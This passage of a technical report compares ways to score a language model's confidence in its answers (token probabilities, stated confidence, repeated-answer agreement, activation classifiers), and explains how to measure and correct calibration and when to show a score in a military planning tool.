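This result could occur even if stated confidence were simply a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict withholding very well in any model that withholds answers when its confidence is low. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median AUC of 0.64, but distinguished right answers from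 wrong ones no better than chance (0.49). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness, which seems to hold for these four models but less well for models that reason first.

For a display, which score better separates correct from incorrect answers matters more than why it does. In the same four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B), token probabilities had AUC values of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The highest value for token probabilities is below the 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o on questions from the same source, so a score's usefulness varies between tests even for one model.

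The ranking changed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The reasoning largely settles which letter such a model will give as its answer, so the probability of that letter reflects little of any uncertainty earlier in the reasoning.

Another large comparison found that models' stated confidence and token probabilities are only weakly correlated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks. On individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

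One reason is that the stated numbers barely vary. Many of the smaller models gave an 8 or a 10 out of 10 to most answers. Kumaran saw an extreme case in Gemma 4 31B, which gave 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of questions from one exam set. A designer can spot this by plotting the scores, without grading any answers.

Asking the model to state its confidence on a finer scale may help. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was right 78.3% of the time when the model gave scores from 0 to 10 and 75.3% when it chose from three phrases, compared with 73.1% for a simple majority. This was a small test of one model. The interface can still translate the model's number into a phrase for the user.

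### The wording of the request

Stated confidence also depends on how the tool asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed but reworded the request for the probability that it was right, or asked for the probability that it was wrong and subtracted that from one. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, although the meaning of the request had not changed. If a planning tool sends every answer below 80% to a human checker, whether those 4% to 9% of answers get checked depends on the wording of a hidden prompt.

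Earlier remarks in the conversation can also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before the question, and all three raised the stated confidence and weakened its link with token probabilities. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly improve the match. An officer who praises or criticizes the tool could therefore change the next score without improving the next answer. A separate query with fixed wording and none of the earlier conversation should reduce this risk.

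Instructions to withhold doubtful answers are just as sensitive to wording. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which withheld fewer than 5% of its answers until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases on Gemma. With the threshold at 100%, where a model should withhold nearly everything, 13 of the 20 led it to withhold more than 80% of its answers.

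A model's confidence score depends on the wording of the prompt, so a calibration figure obtained with one wording does not apply to another. A buyer should ask for the exact prompt along with the test results.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A tool can also ask the same question several times and count how many of the new answers match the first. This measures how stable the answer is. The method doesn't need token probabilities, but asking three more times makes each question cost about four times as much. The model must also produce its answers with some randomness, because otherwise they could all be identical.

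For answers longer than a name or number, the tool has to group the replies by meaning. Semantic entropy is a common way to turn the groups into a score. In its simplest form, with $p_c$ as the share of replies in group $c$, it is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If seven of ten replies give a runway length of 2,400 metres in various wordings and three give 3,000 metres, the entropy $H$ is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0. The version Zhang and colleagues used weights each group of replies with the same meaning by token probabilities instead of counting replies. Neither version gives the probability that an answer is right, so a tool cannot show the result as a percentage until someone has fitted it to answers marked right or wrong.

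Agreement between answers fails seriously when the model repeats an error. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, all three extra answers agreed with the first on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. In one case, randomness changed the wording of a wrong account of where ambulances originated but not the misconception. Agreement was the weakest of their scores at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the table shows.

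| Score | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Number stated in a second query | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| Average of agreement and the number stated with the answer | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

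Some of the weakness comes from the small number of samples. Three extra answers allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), which produces many ties. More samples would give finer scores but would not remove errors the samples share. Averaging the agreement score with the model's stated confidence seemed to help one model and hurt the other, but with so few errors, both differences could be due to chance.

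Agreement is also misleadingly low when a question has several right answers, as with the request for a headache drug. It works best when a question has only one right answer and the model guesses differently each time if it doesn't know the answer.

### A classifier on internal activations

The last method requires the model's weights, so only the company that built the model or a team that runs it itself can use it. The team has the model answer questions with known answers and records the activations at a fixed point, such as just after the answer. It then trains a small classifier to predict from these activations whether the answer was right. Running the classifier adds negligible computing, because the model produces the activations anyway. The main expenses are marking the answers and paying the engineers.

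There is good evidence that a model's activations contain a confidence signal that affects the model's behavior. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's activations that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting toward low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting toward high confidence.

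A signal that controls whether a model answers may still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the signal had separated right answers from wrong ones well, the few answers Gemma gave in the low-confidence condition should have been much more accurate than the rest.

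In Kumaran's later study, a classifier trained on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer had an AUC of about 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit to that answer, but only about 0.66 for predicting whether it was correct. Kumaran got close to the same AUC for correctness by combining token probabilities with two kinds of stated confidence, so access to the weights gave almost no improvement over simpler scores in predicting correctness on those questions.

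A classifier can also learn to recognise a question's topic rather than whether the answer is right. If most of the marked answers about domestic airfields are right and most of those about foreign airfields are wrong, it may give low scores to answers about a foreign airfield that the model is usually right about. The classifier is also trained for one version of one model, so the team must test it again, and probably retrain it, when the model changes.

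### What later training does to calibration

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which rewards it for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This second stage can reward a firm answer without rewarding an accurate probability, which is a plausible reason for calibration to get worse.

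Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of this training that teaches a model to follow requests. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.191 for the pretrained models and 0.287 for the tuned models. In the larger tuned models, token probabilities were often close to 1, so they differed little from one answer to another. The pretrained models saw two worked examples in their prompts while the tuned models received instructions, which may explain some of the difference between them. The comparison also doesn't isolate which part of the training caused the change.

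Older findings explain why asking for a number became common. Meyer and colleagues trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human feedback, a stated number could be better than token probabilities. Evaluations in 2024 found widespread overconfidence and no way of asking that worked best everywhere. Few people would now choose the models tested in these papers for a new tool, but the 2026 studies also found no single best way of asking.

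Later training can also aim to improve calibration. Meyer and colleagues list several methods that teach a model to express its confidence. One uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train it to add a confidence score to each statement in a long text.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers pay some attention to calibration but don't give buyers the figures they need. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Mythos Preview includes honesty tests for invented facts and false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary by an outside writer, reports that the card counts calibration as part of honesty and that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But a model that rarely invents facts can still be badly calibrated.

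Independent benchmarks are more useful. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, publishes calibration results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. It uses each model's stated confidence and calculates a root-mean-square error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results as of February 2026:

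| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |

Errors of this size almost certainly reflect severe overconfidence. Some of the error may come from the answer key, since a 2025 investigation suggested that about 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. On the easier questions of ConfidenceBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of only about 7 points. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

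Developers have since replaced all three models, but a model that knows more does not necessarily judge better when to decline. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Although this measures behaviour rather than a confidence score, it concerns the same weakness.

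### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Designers can no longer choose between token probabilities and stated confidence for several of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove requests for token probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". That setting is not available for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but using it turns off the model's reasoning, which may make the answers worse.

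Even a model that returns token probabilities may return only the one for the chosen token. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Several developers could get the chosen token's probability, but requests for the alternatives failed or came back empty. In the airfield example, the tool would then receive the 0.60 but not the 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, and couldn't calculate the 0.75.

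Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The request produces no error, so a developer could miss the problem. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the probabilities had disappeared. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

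The same interfaces limit repeated sampling. Anthropic's interface returns one answer per call, and its newer models don't let developers lower the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. A designer can still repeat the question, but has little control over how much the answers vary.

### A rule for choosing

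Access narrows the options before quality comes into it. The table gives a starting point for each situation, based on the evidence above.

| Access to the model | Task | Score to try first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no reasoning before the answer | Choice from a fixed list | Normalised token probability | None |
| Token probabilities, no reasoning before the answer | Short factual answer | Probability of "true" | One short query |
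| Text only, or a model that reasons first | Fixed list or short factual answer | Stated number | A few tokens, or one short query |
| Text only | Page of text | Stated number for each claim | Splitting the page and scoring every claim |
| Model weights and many marked answers | Any task with answers to check against | A classifier, compared with the simpler scores | Little per answer, but considerable work to build |

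Agreement between repeated answers is not in the table because it takes more model calls than asking the model to state its confidence, and it did worse in the one direct comparison here. It is worth adding as a second score when wrong answers are likely to vary and the tool can make several calls per question.

The designer should then test two or three candidate scores on graded questions from the tool's own work, using the exact model version and prompt that users will get. The designer can drop any score that is nearly the same for every answer. Among the rest, if the difference in AUC is too large to be due to chance, the score with the highest AUC is usually the best choice, because scores that are too high or too low can be corrected later. If two scores perform about equally well, the designer should choose the one that costs less to run.

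A team that can get both token probabilities and stated confidence has reason to keep both, even if it displays only one. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating high stated confidence with a low internal probability as a warning. If the stated confidence for the runway length is 95% but the token probabilities suggest 40%, the tool can send that answer to a person to check before showing any score.

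## Measuring and correcting the score before display

Even a strong model's raw confidence score can be badly wrong. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A tool that displayed those scores unchanged would present answers as certain when about one in five was wrong.

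To find and correct errors like this, a team needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions like those users will bring to the tool, ideally a random sample from a trial with real staff.
2. Run them through the exact model version, prompt and settings that users will get, and log every answer with its raw score.
3. Have people who know the subject mark each answer without seeing the score.
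4. Sort the answers by task type and, within each type, by confidence band. Compare average confidence with accuracy in each group.
5. Fit a correction on some of the answers.
6. Apply it to the remaining answers and measure calibration and discrimination again.

The third step takes nearly all the effort. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) did the calculations for 1,065 answers with 130 lines of code that ran in about 21 milliseconds.

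### How many marked answers it takes

The accuracy measured in a band is an estimate from a sample. If $n$ answers fall in the band and a share $p$ of them are right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the 100-answer test, 35 of the 50 answers shown at 90% were right. That is 70%, plus or minus 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 83%. This is enough to show that 90% is too high, but not to say whether the label should be 60% or 80%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of answers needed for a chosen margin:

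$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

| Marked answers in one band, 70% of them right | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 323 | ±5 points |
| 2,017 | ±2 points |

These numbers apply to one band of one task type. A tool with four task types and three bands for each has twelve groups, so it needs 3,876 marked answers for a margin of 5 points in every group, or 972 for a margin of 10. In practice it needs more, because answers don't spread evenly over the bands. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common scores accounted for 78% to 92% of its responses. A team may have to merge the sparse bands.

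The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If 50 questions draw on the same airfield directory and one bad page causes ten errors, the 50 answers carry less information than 50 independent answers would. The symmetrical margin is also misleading near 100%. When 18 of 20 answers are right, an exact calculation puts the true accuracy between 68% and 99%.

Fitting a correction takes fewer marked answers than checking how accurate the corrected scores are. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected the token probabilities of open models on mathematics problems, and 50 marked examples were enough to reduce the calibration error substantially. Easy question sets needed more examples, because a small random sample from them contains few errors. A correction with one or two adjustable numbers is fitted to all the answers, while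 the accuracy of a confidence band is estimated only from the answers in that band. A team with 200 marked answers may therefore be able to fit a reasonable correction but not to show that its 90% label is right to within five percentage points.

### Why ECE changes with the bands

Wide bands can hide opposite errors, as a variant of the 100-answer test showed, but narrow bands hold fewer answers, so chance alone can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated. Suppose a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated. In a band of 100 answers, the observed accuracy will still miss 80% by about 3 points on average. In a band of ten, it will miss by about 10 points. ECE ignores the direction of each miss, so misses above and below 80% don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated score measured in bands of ten gets an ECE of around 0.10.

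*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bands that gives the least biased ECE grows with the sample size. In Khan and Misri's data, the average ECE across four groups of questions rose from 0.133 with five bands to 0.156 with twenty for the same scores. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bands and answers used to compute it, and a vendor could choose the bands that give the lowest figure.

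A simulation shows how much of an ECE could be due to chance. The tester randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its score as the probability that it is right, and then calculates the ECE. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of ECEs that perfectly calibrated scores would produce on the same questions. Khan and Misri found that such scores could produce an ECE of up to 0.195 for a group of 25 answers before the result became suspicious, compared with 0.052 for a group of 681.

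### Three ways to correct a score

The crudest correction replaces every score with the accuracy of its band. In the 100-answer test, 90% becomes 70% and 60% stays the same. The ECE falls from 0.10 to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.555 because the answers keep their order. The Brier score improves from 0.245 to 0.225, though showing 65% on every answer would give 0.2275. The officer now sees scores that match the accuracy of each band, but can still barely tell which answers are wrong.

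Real scores usually take more than two values, so teams tend to fit a curve instead. Two of the standard curves work on log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100%:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

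A $T$ above 1 pulls scores toward 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from it. When the model chooses among several options, the tool divides every option's raw score $z_k$ by $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The 4.1 that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o was a temperature of this kind. The setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers is also called temperature and uses the same arithmetic, but here $T$ changes only the score.

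Logistic scaling, usually called Platt scaling, adds a second number that can move all the scores up or down:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

A program typically fits both curves by picking the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team has to cap it first. Khan and Misri cap it at 99.99%.

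Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It looks for the function $g$ that never decreases as the score rises and comes closest to the marks $y_i$, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong:

$$\min_g \sum_i \bigl(g(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

The program starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores when the higher score has the lower accuracy. Suppose 20 answers scored 70% are right 60% of the time, 20 scored 80% are right 75% of the time, and 20 scored 90% are right 65% of the time. The program merges the last two groups and gives both scores their combined accuracy of 70%.

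Applied to the 100-answer test, the three methods give these results:

| Correction | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.555 |
| Temperature, $T$ = 2.4 | 71% | 54% | 0.035 | 0.555 |
| Platt, $a$ = 0.25, $b$ = 0.31 | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.555 |
| Isotonic | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.555 |

A single temperature can't lower the 90% without changing the 60%, which was already correct. It also can't move a score across 50%, which matters for weak models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested the stated confidence of eleven small open models. Gemma 3 1B answered only 25.5% of school science questions correctly while expressing near certainty. Its ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with the best temperature and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. Its AUC was 0.516, so even after Platt scaling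 the score was of little use for identifying wrong answers.

Shen also proves that a strictly increasing correction never changes the AUC. Any cut-off on the corrected score selects the same answers as some cut-off on the original one. Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, because it merges different scores, creating ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about five, leaving fewer places to set a cut-off.

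Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in 2017 by showing that it beat more complicated methods on image classifiers. For the confidence scores that language models state, Platt scaling looks like the better default. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On a multiple-choice exam, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling, at 0.021 against 0.026. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero, and argues that there is little reason to accept this restriction. The exception is a very small sample, where one parameter is easier to estimate than two.

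### Opposite errors in two task types

Suppose a tool shows 80% confidence on 200 answers. Of these, 100 are equipment lookups, with 90 right, and 100 are travel-time estimates, with 70 right. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers are right, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the tool is ten points underconfident on lookups and ten points overconfident on estimates. A correction that uses only the score can't fix this, because it would have to change the same 80% to 90% for lookups and 70% for estimates.

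With a separate correction for each task, the displayed score is 90% for lookups and 70% for travel-time estimates. The pooled AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.66 because the score now reflects which task is easier, but the AUC within each task is still 0.5. An officer who already knows that travel-time estimates are less reliable than lookups learns nothing new from this improvement.

Khan and Misri, who work at Intel, found this pattern in a study they published in November 2026. Their model, Laya, is a small classifier rather than a chatbot. It reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable, but the questions with the longest lists behaved quite differently from those with short ones:

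| Options per question | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 681 | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| 12 | 270 | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Among the 12-option questions, 184 answers had a score of 0.99 or more, and 82.1% of them were right. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions, the pooled ECE worsened to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite changes. With a separate temperature for each group, the pooled ECE fell to 0.039, and the same 184 answers had an average score of 0.830, close to their real accuracy.

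Refitting did not remove the confident mistakes. One ticket complained that the site never finished loading after the customer entered a password. Laya filed it under "password" and the answer key said "login". The score went from 100% to 93%, which would still persuade most readers. (It is also a mistake that a human marker might have let pass.)

Part of the overconfidence came from a correction already built into the model. For long lists, the released file stored a temperature of 0.1, which the software raised to 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes scores more extreme, and these scores needed a total temperature of about 2. Buyers should therefore test scores even when a vendor calls them calibrated.

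Khan and Misri also tried to set a cut-off so that at most 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the original scores, a single cut-off accepted only 6.9% of the answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. With the refitted scores, it accepted 46.3%, of which 10.5% were wrong. But a separate cut-off for each group did nearly as well on the original scores, accepting 45.4% with 10.3% wrong. Most of the benefit came from separating the groups, which a team can do without fitting a curve.

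The study shows the danger of pooling clearly, but its data are weak. A language model wrote all the items and supplied the answer key, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model. Other studies provide good evidence of the danger, though. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of similar models, describes one with an overall ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. *Zuse* (2026), which tested models in many European languages, found that calibration errors varied by task rather than by language. An allied staff would therefore need marked answers more urgently for a new task than for a new language.

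Splitting by task also has limits. Within Laya's short lists, scores were overconfident by 15 points for some categories of text and underconfident by 22 for others. Finer groups would show more of these differences but leave fewer answers in each group. Splitting makes sense where there is reason to expect a difference, such as a different source of data, and where each group has enough answers to test it.

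### Checking on questions the correction has not seen

A correction looks better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones. In Khan and Misri's study, isotonic regression reduced the average group ECE to 0.000 on the answers used for fitting, but only to 0.108 on answers left out of the fitting, compared with 0.143 for the original scores.

A team with few marked answers can use cross-fitting to avoid wasting any. The team divides the answers into five parts, fits the correction on four, and applies it to the fifth. It repeats this until every answer has a score from a correction fitted without that answer. With cross-fitting, the temperatures gave an average group ECE of 0.073.

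Dividing the questions at random still overstates how well the correction works, because similar questions end up on both sides. Khan and Misri's items came in seven sets, such as hardware faults and urgency ratings. When they held out one whole set at a time, the average group ECE was 0.099, and the correction made calibration worse on two of the seven sets. For a military tool, holding out a whole exercise, theatre or month imitates real use better than holding out random questions.

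Transferring a correction between models can fail far more badly. Ma and colleagues applied corrections fitted for Qwen3 4B on school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems. The ECE rose by 0.46 with isotonic regression and by 0.66 with Platt scaling. Some other transfers helped, but it was impossible to tell from the scores alone which ones would.

### What military use makes harder

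Marked answers are scarce. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public test of defence knowledge with 973 multiple-choice questions across eight task types, but only 69 of them concern analytical assessment. If a model got 70% of those right, the margin of error would be 11 percentage points for all 69 questions, and 19 points for each band if they were split equally into three. Language models wrote the questions and filtered them for quality and difficulty, so accuracy on them may differ from accuracy on the questions officers ask.

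For *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) had former or serving US Army experts write or check 180 questions on combat arms, 446 on combat medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military topics. The researchers keep the question sets private for national security reasons, and describe sets written entirely by experts as substantially more expensive. A second language model marked the answers, which saves labour but introduces that model's mistakes into the calibration figures.

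For many questions in intelligence, nobody ever learns the answer, or the people who learn it can't tell the team that maintains the tool. Research on human analysts shows how large this problem is. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts and noted that nobody had previously made a concerted effort to measure the accuracy of a large set of assessments. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports but could code only 2,013 as probabilities.

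Missing outcomes shrink the sample and can also make the measured accuracy misleading. Suppose a tool gives 100 forecasts at 80%, and staff eventually learn the outcomes of 60, of which 48 were right. The measured accuracy is exactly 80%, but the other 40 forecasts could all be right or all be wrong, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The questions with known outcomes are probably the easier ones, such as the position of a unit that a drone later filmed. Unless there is reason to think the unknown cases resemble the known ones, the 80% applies only to the kinds of questions whose answers tend to become known.

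Without outcome data, a designer can't tell whether taking ten points off every score as a precaution would improve calibration or worsen it. The 2,013 coded forecasts were underconfident, so such a cut would have made their calibration worse. People made those forecasts, but the same arithmetic applies to model scores. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that correcting a bias requires first knowing its direction and size, and warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident.

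A unit that handles classified material can fit a correction on an isolated network, because the work takes only an ordinary laptop and three columns of data (the score, the mark and the task type). Review is harder, because outsiders who might catch a mistake in the marking can't see the questions.

Measuring rare errors or rare events takes large samples. If a team marks $n$ answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To support a label of 99%, the team therefore needs about 300 answers in that band, all correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a commercial model made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with a score of 0.97 or more. Even with that many answers, its true error rate in the band could be from about 0.3% to 1.6%.

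Suppose a tool predicts each evening whether an enemy brigade will move overnight, which happens on one night in a hundred. If it always answers "no" with 99% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and misses every move. Staff would need about 2,000 nights of data to see 20 moves. They can build a test set with extra examples of movement, but they must then weight the answers back to their real frequency, or the correction will be fitted to a rate of movement far above the real one.

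An adversary can also change the conditions after the test. Every method here assumes that future questions resemble the marked ones, and even small differences can break that assumption. When Khan and Misri put their test texts into capital letters, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and a correction fitted on the normal text gave only 63% of the improvement that a new one would have given. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set cut-offs on the official development part of a public dataset, aiming for 90% reliability. On the official test part, reliability for Moroccan Arabic was 80%.

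Those failures were unintentional, but an opponent can also cause failures deliberately. Planting a false runway length in open sources, for example, can make the model give wrong answers with high confidence, and graded answers from before the deception will not reveal it. A team can add forged documents to the test as a separate task type, but the resulting figure would cover only the kinds of forgery the team thought of.

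### When the data justify no number

Some tasks should get no confidence score. The clearest case is a task where experts can't agree on what counts as right, such as recommending a course of action, because there are no agreed answers to fit a score to. The same applies to a task with no graded answers of its own. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which corrected models' forecasts of experimental results, states that its method can't be used for a new kind of experiment with no past outcomes.

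Other tasks have some marked answers, but too few. A useful test is whether the margin of error crosses a point at which the officer would act differently. If staff must check any answer below 80%, a band where 18 of 20 answers were right shouldn't be labelled 90%, since the true accuracy could be 68%. Merging bands may solve this. If the accuracy of the whole task type is still too uncertain, the only remedy is to mark more answers.

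Shen illustrates how hard a strict standard is to meet. The procedure approves a model for a task only if it finds a cut-off above which, with 95% confidence, the error rate stays within a set limit. With 200 marked questions per task and a limit of 20%, it approved 3 of 22 combinations of model and task. With a limit of 10% it approved none, although the best model was wrong on about 8% of a much larger set of science questions. The sample was too small to confirm an error rate below 10%, because even with 16 errors in 200 answers, or 8%, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

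Relying on a figure from a similar task is unsafe. Shen applied cut-offs chosen to keep errors below 20% on science questions to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

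## Deciding whether an imperfect score is better than none

Even a corrected score is rarely exact, and a team with few answers marked right or wrong may have only a raw score to show. A score matters only if it affects what the reader does. An officer who sees a percentage beside a runway length either uses that length or looks it up, so the harm from a bad score is the needless lookups and missed errors it causes.

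The 100-answer test can put numbers on this. The tool shows 90% on 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% on the other 50, of which 30 are right. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 unit, perhaps ten minutes of an officer's time, and always fixes an error, while an uncaught error costs 4. Accepting an answer that has probability $p$ of being right then costs $(1-p) \times 4$ on average, so checking is cheaper whenever $p$ is below 75%. For an error cost of $L$, the rule is

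$$\text{check if } (1-p)L > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p < 1 - \frac{1}{L}$$

An officer who believes the displayed scores checks the 50 answers marked 60%, which costs 50, and accepts the 50 marked 90%, where 15 errors cost another 60. The total is 110. Without scores, an officer who knows that the tool is right 65% of the time would check everything at a cost of 100, so the display makes that officer worse off. It helps an officer who would otherwise trust every answer, because the 35 errors would cost 140.

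If an error costs 3, the threshold falls to about 67%. Using the displayed score now costs 95, compared with 100 for checking everything and 105 for accepting everything, so using the same miscalibrated score is the best of the three options. The table adds other error costs and the result for corrected scores of 70% and 60%.

| Cost of an error | Check below | Scores as shown (90%, 60%) | Corrected scores (70%, 60%) | Check everything | Accept everything |
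|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 67% | 95 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 4 | 75% | 110 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 170 | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| 20 | 95% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 700 |

The displayed confidence of 90% is 20 points too high in every row, but it does harm only when an error costs 4 or 8. In those rows the threshold lies between the true accuracy of 70% and the displayed 90%, so the officer accepts answers that needed checking. Miscalibration does harm when it moves answers across the threshold for action. Here that happens at any error cost between 3.3 and 10, and just below 10 the officer's cost is almost twice that of checking everything. The ECE is 0.10 in every row, so it isn't enough to decide whether to show the score.

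Scores that are too low can also push answers below the threshold. If 50 answers are right 80% of the time but the tool marks them 60%, an officer facing an error cost of 4 spends 50 on checks when accepting the answers would have cost 40. A needless check wastes at most the price of one check, but the loss from a wrongly accepted answer grows with the cost of the error.

Correcting the scores removes the harm but adds little value, because this score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Using it beats both checking every answer and accepting every answer only when an error costs between 2.5 and 3.3 times as much as a check. Suppose a better score split the same 100 answers into 50 that are right 90% of the time and 50 that are right 40% of the time. With calibrated labels, that score would beat both alternatives when an error costs between 1.7 and 10 times as much as a check.

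Whether the score is worth showing also depends on what users would do without it. At an error cost of 4, the uncorrected display breaks even if a quarter of the staff would otherwise trust every answer and the rest would check every answer. It saves money if more than a quarter would trust every answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who saw no scores, agreed with the model in 82% of cases, but they could not look answers up. Checks can also miss errors. If a check catches only half of them, the threshold for accepting an answer at an error cost of 4 falls to 50%, and an officer should accept all 100 answers with or without the score.

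### What a ten-point error does to decisions

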